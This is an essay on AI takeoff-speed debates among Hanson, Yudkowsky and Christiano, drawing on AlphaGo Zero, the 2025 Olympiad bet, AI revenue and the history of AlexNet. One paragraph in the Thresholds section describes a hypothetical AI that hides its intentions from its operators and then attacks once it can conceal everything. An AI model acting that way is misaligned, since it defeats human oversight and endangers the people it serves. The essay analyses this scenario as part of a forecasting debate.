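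The essay argued that a better transformer would help with speech, images and text alike. A reader objected that the improvements Yudkowsky meant were the changes a system makes to its own way of thinking. In a neural network these are changes to the parameters, and an adjustment that helps one network is nearly useless to another. But Yudkowsky had also supported his case in 2008 by observing that few algorithms found general use among human programmers, and on that point the field has moved towards Hanson's view.

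Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. According to the essay, the compute used to train machine-learning models doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, and progress nearly always depended on this increase. Some readers thought researchers' time had been scarcer than compute. One argued that the 2017 paper on transformers would have helped researchers in 2008 more than modern chips would have.

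The essay's author answered with figures for 2012 to 2020. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for one image-recognition task 44-fold, while total compute per training run had grown more than 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a bit under a third of the combined gain. Another reader thought even that share was too high, because the task was so narrow. The figures support Hanson for those years, but they don't show how either factor would change once AI systems did the research.

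Whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones proved harder to score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundred little things, which sounds like Hanson's view. A reader replied that the transformer is a simple idea and that most of the difference between the two models came from compute. Researchers have since measured more directly how much individual methods contribute to language models.

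Another reader thought the verdict on Cyc should count for more, because someone who admired Cyc should have expected AI to need a lot of custom engineering for different skills, not one simple network trained to predict text. Yudkowsky has claimed credit for this point, and says he argued in the original debate that simple designs would generalise widely. The essay's author searched the book for the passage Yudkowsky described and could not find it.

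One commenter judged Yudkowsky clearly more accurate about the generality of AI designs and how soon general AI might come, and Hanson clearly more accurate about compute, capital and large projects that sell their output to the world. This seems fairer than a single score. It also suggests that the two men were right about different parts of the same development, since many companies can know how to build even a very general system.

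### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence came from the board game Go. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game without studying human play. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability $p$ for each possible move and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The network's parameters are random at first, so both outputs are useless.

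The program plays against itself, and before each move it runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the estimate to the record of every move that led there. At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

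Here $Q$ is the average estimate for the move so far, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search.

When the simulations are finished, the share of them that went to each move, written $\pi$, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search found that it led to strong positions and spent 60 per cent of its simulations on it. Training then shifts the network's guess from 10 towards 60 per cent. At the end of the game, training also shifts the estimates $v$ towards the actual result $z$, which is 1 or −1. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the error it reduces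 is

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum \pi \log p$$

In AlphaGo Zero, a better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better examples to learn from. Yudkowsky stressed that the program never redesigns its own code. He thought it showed that something resembling foom could happen without self-improvement in the full sense.

DeepMind reported that the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it won a match against AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat the later version AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

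Whether this was a discontinuity depends on the trend. DeepMind rated its programs on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

| Program | Date | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | October 2017 | 5,185 |

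AlphaGo's rating rose by about 114 points a month from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Master. At that rate it would have reached nearly 5,900 by October 2017, about 700 points above AlphaGo Zero's actual rating. The trend covers only fifteen months, but these figures show no jump in playing strength in 2017.

Over a longer record, the first AlphaGo was modestly ahead of the trend. In 2008 a program beat a professional who had given it a handicap of nine extra stones at the start, and by 2013 four stones were enough. A straight line through those results reaches even games, with no handicap, around the end of 2016. AlphaGo won even games in October 2015, about a year ahead of that line. The comparison is rough, because the professionals differed in strength and DeepMind used much more hardware than earlier programmers had. By early 2017 DeepMind's program was also beating the best players in the world,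 which is harder than winning even games against an ordinary professional.

AlphaGo Zero did change the role of human knowledge. People had developed tactics and opening sequences over centuries, and the program improved by discarding them all. Hanson had argued that AI would advance slowly because it needed such inherited content. Yudkowsky took the result as strong evidence that AI did not need it, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his statement at length.

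Hanson replied that he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. Go has exact rules, a clear winner and no hidden information, so a machine can produce unlimited practice games and score them without error. Few tasks outside games have these features. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, and language models such as GPT-4 learned from a very large body of human writing. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a machine can do without human content where practice is easy to generate and the score is reliable.

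It is also weak evidence for a lasting local lead. DeepMind published the method, and by May 2018 Facebook had released an open-source Go program based on it that beat leading professionals.

DeepMind's next version, AlphaZero, learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go by the same method. In chess it passed Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training, with about 5,000 specialised chips generating its practice games. In a 1,000-game match it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is a lead of about 52 Elo points, or about one year of progress, since the best chess programs had been gaining roughly 50 points a year. The real gap may be larger, because frequent draws at this level make it look smaller. Learning three games with one method was more unusual, but nobody had a long-running measure of that.

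### One large event and Hanson's citation test

Hanson also had a statistical answer to AlphaGo Zero. One big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, because every reasonable estimate already includes a few big ones. In the same way, one big advance is weak evidence of how lumpy AI research is. He added that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

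To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose large advances come at random, on average once in 20 years if AI is an ordinary field and once in 5 years if it is unusually lumpy. The chance of at least one in a decade is 39 per cent in an ordinary field and 86 per cent in a lumpy one, so seeing at least one roughly doubles the odds that AI is lumpy. The chance of at least two is 9 per cent in an ordinary field and 59 per cent in a lumpy one, so seeing at least two multiplies the odds by more than six.

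Yudkowsky had asked what could change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. About ten years after their first debate, Hanson proposed a test. Larger advances tend to get more citations than smaller ones, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually unequal citations. Even if progress in machine learning had become lumpy only in the previous five years, he thought there would be enough papers to show it.

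His baseline came from a review of research on science, published in the journal *Science* in March 2018. Fields differ greatly in how often their papers cite one another. But dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives most fields nearly the same distribution. A paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 10 then scores the same as one with 6 in a field that averages 2. The shared distribution is close to lognormal, so the logarithms of the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

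The width of that bell curve, its standard deviation $\sigma$, measures how unequal the citations are. If $\sigma$ is 1.1, the top 1 per cent of papers receive about 11 per cent of all citations. If it is 2, they receive about 37 per cent. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields, but he did not present the figures needed to settle the question.

Readers of Hanson's proposal objected that important work might never be published. Companies have good reasons to hide their best methods, and most citations come from academic papers. Hanson answered that the people who called AI progress lumpy were pointing to published results, so published papers were the right place to look. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites AlphaGo Zero, but it does not address a large advance that a company keeps secret.

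Hanson himself raised a more serious difficulty, which is that researchers may cite a paper according to its rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution. The year's best paper would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better, and every field would show the same citation curve however lumpy its progress. He thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence before accepting it. But the review he relied on also describes a model in which papers gain citations partly because they already have many, which could make citations unequal even among papers of similar merit. Hanson later suggested that the value of patents might be a more direct measure.

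Another reader argued that no past data could settle the question, because AI might become lumpy only after it crosses a threshold and begins to improve itself. Hanson answered that anyone who presents AlphaGo Zero as evidence of this new lumpiness is claiming that AI has already crossed a relevant threshold.

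## Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether a weaker version comes first

Hanson expected gradual progress because rival teams would copy one another. In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar forecast without relying on copying. Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, first in a running commentary and then in a live conversation with Christiano. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), contains both, along with long passages from the essay.

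Christiano's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build it first.
2. A slightly worse general AI would already have large effects on the economy and on military power.
3. Large effects will therefore come before general AI.

The slightly worse version has its own slightly worse predecessor, and so on. If each step down loses only a little, the chain leads back to today's systems without a leap. Christiano thought the history of technology supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Yudkowsky accepted that precursors nearly always exist, but denied that a design nearly as good must have nearly as large an effect.

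### Doubling in four years or in one

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output doubles in four years if it grows by 19 per cent a year. When the two men spoke, it was growing by 3 or 4 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it about every twenty years. Christiano expected a slow takeoff by this definition, and he also expected output to double in eight years (9 per cent a year) before it doubled in two (41 per cent).

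The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined the terms differently. AI Impacts points out that his slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition.

A hypothetical economy shows what passes the test. It starts with 100 units of ordinary output, which grows by 3 per cent a year, and 2 units of AI output. Each year, AI output triples in one case and grows tenfold in the other.

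| Year | Total output if AI output triples | Growth | Total output if AI output grows tenfold | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | | 102 | |
| 1 | 109 | 7% | 123 | 21% |
| 2 | 124 | 14% | 306 | 149% |
| 3 | 163 | 32% | | |
| 4 | 275 | 68% | | |
| 5 | 602 | 119% | | |

If AI output triples each year, total output more than doubles over the first four years, then doubles within a single year for the first time in year 5. This is Christiano's slow takeoff. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, total output more than doubles in year 2, after growing by only about a third over the previous four years. This is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grows at a constant rate.

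*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* also argues that AI can improve gradually and still be too small a part of the economy to affect total output until shortly before it dominates. The criterion therefore measures how early AI changes the economy, which is only indirect evidence of whether general AI arrives through a discontinuity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, working for AI Impacts, looked for historical cases where output doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not over the 1,200 years before. He did not count this case, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. He found two apparent precedents, roughly around the beginning of farming. Christiano had believed that a fast takeoff would break any plausible precedent, and he accepted that this was wrong. He remained sceptical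 of the figures, which rely on estimates of ancient populations.

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own criterion, at about 30 per cent, and the chance of the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagined at 10 to 20 per cent. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a slow takeoff a 69 per cent chance, and the debate moved their estimate only about four points towards Yudkowsky.

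Yudkowsky's main forecast was that the world economy would keep growing by about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. He thought output was very unlikely to double in any four-year period before then.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's most important counterexample was human evolution. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the biological equipment of the human brain, but far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. Chimpanzees do not drive cars or build spaceships, even badly.

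According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The earlier increase changed little, while the later one came with language, mathematics and eventually nuclear weapons. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the history of AI since 1955, those seven million years correspond to about one year. The essay calls this comparison very forced, but on that scale AI systems with little economic value would precede human-level ones by only about a year.

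Like AI Impacts, Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. An ability that nothing selects for can remain far below what a simple change would make possible, then improve very quickly once selection happens to favour it. AI developers want useful systems, so they would make any simple change that greatly increased usefulness as soon as they could. The essay compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. Its sales would rise sharply once it opened one, but few companies would overlook such an easy gain for so long.

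Yudkowsky partly agreed, expecting generality to develop somewhat differently in AI because people were deliberately trying to produce it. But humans evolved through a fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape, and brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could also design nuclear power plants. He concluded that small changes to a mind can make it capable of many new kinds of task at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He also complained that Christiano had explained why AI might differ from evolution without showing that its progress would be smooth.

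In a later discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, one participant thought such changes probably existed and asked whether AI developers would fail to find them. Developers would probably find a change early if it made each new system a little more useful. If it brought no benefit until several parts were in place, they could miss it for years, however much they wanted useful systems. The human example shows that a small change can have an enormous effect, but it is weak evidence about how long people looking for such a change would miss it.

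### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's broader objection was that a partial version of a technology may do almost nothing. In 1942 physicists at the University of Chicago built the first nuclear reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. An hour earlier their pile was nearly the same size but produced hardly any power. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their successful aircraft were not versions of it that flew 80 per cent slower. He asked for examples of an earlier company with 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, or a cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that handled a tenth as many transactions.

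Christiano answered that he had no strong view about how much of the technology an earlier system would contain. He claimed that earlier systems could do practically the same things. If one system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he argued, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have started with the earlier one.

Yudkowsky thought self-improvement made it implausible that a weaker version would come first because, like a chain reaction, it would pass very quickly from dying out to exploding. Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. AI progress might then double in speed after a year, again after six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, the explosion would take two years, but people would see the first doubling a year before the end.

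*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* sides with Christiano here. In 2021 programmers, including AI researchers, could already use Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. To rule out a gradual path, Yudkowsky has to assume a wide gap between tools that help AI researchers a little and systems that can do the research alone. Such a gap is possible, but he needs evidence for it, which a comparison with neutrons does not provide.

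Yudkowsky also described a threshold in an AI's own incentives. An AI that wanted to act against its operators would do nothing while it could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing, because it would expect them to catch it. It would act once it could hide everything. Its ability to deceive may have grown smoothly, but the operators would see good behaviour followed by an attack. This could make a hostile act sudden, but it would not stop companies from selling weaker AI systems and changing the economy with them.

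If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, AI could fail Christiano's economic test even if its abilities improve smoothly. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. He thought general AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car. Christiano replied that AI could also improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centres, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build things.

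### Investors who miss what is coming

Christiano also based his view on competition. He expected AI investment to reach trillions of dollars before general AI, so the leading projects would already have made the easy improvements. He did not regard AlphaGo as a counterexample, because individual programmers had written most Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. He also thought AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of the trend.

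Yudkowsky replied with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could know but few do. He argued that in Christiano's world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the real path to general AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. But he thought the history of technology was full of such secrets. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with all the money spent on ways of travelling. Many companies were spending billions on better software when about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo, but nobody else with similar resources was building that kind of program.

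Christiano agreed that a single project can leap ahead when somebody tells its programmers about a trick they have missed. He thought this rarely happened to projects that were already the best in the world. He also said his forecast would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion over all earlier years combined to $1 trillion in a single year.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of this pays for buildings and chips, so it is not the research spending Christiano had in mind, but it supports his forecast that investors would not wait for general AI before investing. It does not show whether they are funding the right path, which was Yudkowsky's question.

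In at least one case, competition has eroded a lead more slowly than Christiano expected. In 2021 he thought that the chipmaker Nvidia was charging about ten times its costs for graphics processors and that rivals would soon force its prices down. Fortune (August 2026) reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* that Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. Revenue does not measure the markup, but Nvidia would probably not have grown this much if its rivals had caught up.

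### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on a prediction that would distinguish their views. Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary progress until shortly before a catastrophe, so their forecasts looked similar up to that point. He suggested that Christiano's world was more likely to have average programmers earning $10 million a year, or a single AI model that cost $10 trillion to train. Christiano did not expect to see many such programmers, or that much spending on one model before people had to confront the dangers of AI.

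In November 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six difficult problems over two days. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Both estimated the chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. Christiano put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at 4 per cent. He gave silver or bronze perhaps a 20 per cent chance and would not have been surprised by either.

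Christiano later clarified on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, that he would judge the bet by the 2025 contest alone. His terms for conceding, also posted there, required a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had given enough fully correct answers for gold. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check.

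On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quoted the company's statement that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which counted as the hardest under the bet's rules. Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result a few days later. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the Manifold market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won.

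Because Yudkowsky had given the event twice Christiano's probability, his win doubles the odds in his favour. An observer who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, or less than that if, as Christiano admitted, neither had thought much about the question. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by only about 10 per cent (0.92 divided by 0.84).

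Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that progress depended more on the effort people put into a problem than on the steady growth of models. He would revise his view less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems, as happened in 2025.

Christiano also explained that the bet tested little of his main argument, because he expected smooth progress mainly in crowded and valuable fields. Proving theorems by computer had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, few people had worked on it, and the economic stakes were low. Yudkowsky had not expected a gold medal either, and put the odds at about five to one against.

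The order of the results fits Christiano's first premise. In July 2024 DeepMind announced that its AI systems had reached the silver-medal standard, though they took up to three days on some problems. So a weaker version came a year before gold, but a year is not much warning.

### AI revenue

In 2023 Christiano proposed testing the two views each year against the revenue of large, general-purpose AI systems. On the slow view, this revenue should grow to tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, general AI arrives while revenue is still lower, but nobody knows how much lower, so he treated each of the six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion as equally likely.

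Each step that revenue passes removes one of the six places where it could have stopped. If the slow view makes the observed revenue $R$ practically certain, the odds shift towards that view by a factor of

$$\frac{6}{6-\log_{10}(R/\$10\text{ million})}$$

At $1 billion a year, roughly Christiano's estimate for 2023, the factor is 1.5. At $100 billion it is 3.

OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024 (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, Sherwood News, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, which means they roughly tripled in three months (*"It surprised us"*, Clubic, May 2026).

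Press reports give higher and more recent totals. Axios cited unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Reuters cited one source for Anthropic's figure at the end of July in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

With the $20 billion in revenue that OpenAI stated, Christiano's formula gives a factor of 2.2, which would lower a 30 per cent chance of a fast takeoff to about 16 per cent. If both unconfirmed press reports are correct, the two companies' combined revenue of about $135 billion gives a factor of 3.2, which would lower the same 30 per cent chance to about 12 per cent. Most of this reduction comes from the figure OpenAI stated.

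It depends much more on the range that Christiano assigned to the fast view. One reader objected that believing in a fast takeoff does not imply any forecast of earlier revenue, just as the conservation of energy does not predict how quickly tritium decays. He also thought it had long been obvious that AI could earn a billion dollars, since translation alone was an industry of about $60 billion a year. Someone who believed in a fast takeoff and had always expected revenue to pass $200 billion would have no reason to change his mind yet.

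Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect weaker AI to stop short of transforming the world, and that each tenfold increase in revenue narrows the range where that limit could lie. He is right, but current revenue is still well below most plausible limits. Even $135 billion is only about 0.1% of world output. Yudkowsky himself accepted in 2021 that AI companions might become a hundred-billion-dollar industry before general AI.

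Revenue is also an imperfect measure of economic effect because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value of its product to customers. The figures also do not show that AI's effects will grow smoothly. In 2021, Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Anthropic later planned for its revenue to grow tenfold a year, or about 1.8-fold a quarter, but it tripled in three months.

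## AlexNet and the parts it took from several fields

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how often a small team can leap ahead of a crowded field. In 2012, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, seemed to do that. They entered a neural network, later named AlexNet, in an image-recognition contest and made over a third fewer errors than the previous year's winner. Within two years, nearly every team in the contest was using their approach. But most of AlexNet's main parts were decades old, and several came from outside AI.

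### The ImageNet contest

In 2006 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that grew to over 15 million images in roughly 22,000 categories. From 2010 a yearly contest used about 1,000 of the categories. Each team trained its program on 1.2 million labelled images, then tested it on images whose labels the organisers kept secret. Because a photograph often shows several objects but has one official label, the program could name five categories per image. The error rate was the share of images for which none of the five was right, so random guessing would give 99.5 per cent. A person who had practised on the categories got 5.1 per cent wrong.

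The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. Programmers first designed features by hand, such as the directions of the edges in a small patch of the picture. A fairly simple statistical program then learned which combinations of features went with which category. AlexNet learned both the features and how they related to the categories from the labelled images.

### From pixels to a label

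*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network that takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. The first layer applies 96 filters. Each filter is a small grid of 363 weights, one for each colour value in a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. The network multiplies each number in the patch by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, for 3,025 positions in all.

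This operation is a convolution, which is why AlexNet is called a convolutional network. A filter that responds to a vertical edge will respond to one anywhere in the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn the same pattern separately for every position. The first layer needs only about 35,000 weights. If each of its 290,400 outputs had a separate weight for every number in the picture, it would need about 44 billion.

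The network replaces negative sums with zero. After some layers it also keeps just the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called pooling, so that a slight shift of the object changes little. Each later layer applies its own filters to the output of the layer before. After training, the first layer's filters matched edges at various angles and blobs of colour, and later layers could combine these into more complicated patterns. AlexNet has five such layers, followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The last layer produces a score $z_k$ for each category, which the network turns into a probability:

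$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training has to set about 60 million parameters so that the right category gets a high probability. Back-propagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error. It can be followed by hand in a network with one input $x$ and two weights, which calculates $h = \max(0, w_1 x)$ and then $y = w_2 h$. If $x = 1$, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, the output is 1. If the right answer is 3 and the error is defined as $(y-3)^2/2$, the error is 2.

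The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. The slope of the error with respect to $y$ is $y - 3 = -2$. Since $y$ changes by $h = 2$ for each unit of $w_2$, the slope for $w_2$ is $-2 \times 2 = -4$. Since $y$ changes by 0.5 for each unit of $h$, the slope for $h$ is $-1$, and the slope for $w_1$ is the same because $x = 1$. Subtracting a tenth of its slope from each weight gives $w_1 = 2.1$ and $w_2 = 0.9$. The output rises to 1.89 and the error falls to about 0.6.

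Each layer reuses the slopes of the layer after it, so a single backward pass gives the slopes for all 60 million parameters. Finding them by nudging one parameter at a time would take 60 million runs of the network. Training adjusted AlexNet's parameters after every 128 images and went through the whole collection about 90 times, for roughly 840,000 adjustments. This took five or six days on two graphics chips in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

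A network with so many parameters can memorise its training images and then fail on new ones. To prevent this, the Toronto team trained it on random crops and mirror images of the photographs. They also used dropout, a technique Hinton's group had only just introduced. Each time the network processed a training image, they switched off a random half of the units in two layers, so that no unit could depend on particular others.

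### A few years ahead of a very short trend

The contest's organisers give the winning error rates in Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues' *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

| Year | Winner's error | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |

The error had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and extending that trend in a straight line gives 23.4 per cent for 2012. AlexNet's error was 7 points lower, which put it about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also uses two other scales, because cutting the error from 50 to 49 per cent is easier than cutting it from 2 to 1. AlexNet is four years ahead on the logarithm of the error and six on its reciprocal. All three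 figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

This is weak evidence that the jump was small, because the earlier trend consists of only two data points, and AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". The organisers also changed some of the categories each year until 2012. The runner-up in 2012 used the older methods and had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. If that result represents what the older methods could do in 2012, they had improved by one percentage point a year since 2010, and AlexNet was nearly ten years ahead of them at that rate.

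Results after 2012 suggest that progress became faster. AlexNet cut the error by 36 per cent, and the average yearly cut over the next two years was also 36 per cent. In proportional terms, 2012 was an ordinary year on a new and much faster trend. Grace noticed jumps accompanied by faster progress in other technologies as well. But the new trend is short too, and greater interest may explain some of the speed, since 36 teams entered in 2014, compared with only 21 in the first three years combined.

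AlexNet's own advance came partly from small steps. A single network had an error of 18.2 per cent, and averaging five of them reduced it to 16.4. Using two chips, which allowed a larger network, cut the error by 1.2 points. A rule that made neighbouring filters compete also cut it by 1.2, and a change to the pooling cut it by 0.3. The Toronto team measured these gains in separate comparisons, so they can't be added up, but they account for a noticeable part of a lead that outsiders saw all at once.

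### A faster change of methods

Researchers' practice changed far more abruptly than the error rate. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most computer vision researchers had believed in designing systems carefully by hand. The field's leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

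In the 2013 contest, the great majority of entries used convolutional networks, and nine of them beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4 per cent. An Oxford group that had come third in 2012 cut its error from 27.0 to 15.2 per cent. By 2014 almost every team had switched to convolutional networks. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history published by the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025) writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards.

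The Toronto team had published both their method and their code for graphics chips, and their lead in the contest lasted about a year, as Hanson would have predicted. Researchers probably also switched so quickly because they expected more progress from the new method. The older methods had stalled, while the AlexNet paper reported that all its experiments suggested further gains from faster chips and larger datasets. A researcher choosing a method for the next five years had more reason to care about those future gains than about AlexNet being three or six years ahead of a trend line.

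### Networks that had already won

Convolutional networks ran on graphics chips before AlexNet. Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU*, traces them to work by Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues in 2006, with further examples in 2009 and 2010. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano built a fast and flexible version, now usually called DanNet. In SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021), Schmidhuber says it won four contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012.

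One of these was a contest in recognising German traffic signs, held in August 2011. The organisers had 32 people label the same test images, and *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, confirms that convolutional networks outperformed them. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), reports an error of 0.54 per cent on this test, about half the human rate and a third of the next best program's. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, they cut the lowest error from 18.5 to 11.2 per cent.

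Hsu says that DanNet's results did not change the field because its datasets were smaller. Size can't be the whole explanation, since one of them had 938,679 training images of Chinese characters in 3,755 classes. But those were small, centred pictures of single characters, so sceptical researchers could keep doubting that a neural network could handle ordinary photographs until one did well on ImageNet.

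DanNet makes AlexNet look less sudden. Networks of this kind had been improving on other tests for several years, and the jump on ImageNet was partly due to no such network having won or come close there before. The Atlantic speed record jumped for a similar reason in 1919. DanNet also fits Christiano's premise that somebody builds a weaker version first, though it preceded AlexNet by only about a year.

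### Where the parts came from

| Part of AlexNet | Origin | Route into AI | Years until 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local filters and pooling | Recordings from the visual cortex of cats, 1959 | Borrowing | 53 |
| A stack of such layers | Fukushima's Neocognitron, 1980 | Borrowing | 32 |
| Back-propagation in neural networks | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Collaboration | 26 |
| The list of categories | WordNet, 1985 | Borrowing | 27 |
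| Programmable graphics chips | Nvidia's CUDA software, 2007 | Borrowing | 5 |

The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in a cat's visual cortex while the cat looked at simple patterns. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the cat's view. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere in a somewhat wider area. AlexNet's filters work roughly like simple cells, and its pooling works roughly like complex cells.

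Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese engineer, used this published description to build the Neocognitron, a computer model with many alternating layers. It had most of AlexNet's layout but learned differently. LeCun trained a network with a similar layout by back-propagation, and by 1990 it could read handwritten digits. The borrowed idea was in use long before AlexNet, on problems small enough for the computers of the time.

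Back-propagation is the one clear case of collaboration. AI researchers had largely given up on neural networks by the early 1970s, and cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, revived them in the 1980s. David Rumelhart, a psychologist, worked there with Hinton and the computer scientist Ronald Williams. In 1986 they showed that back-propagation let a network learn several layers of useful features.

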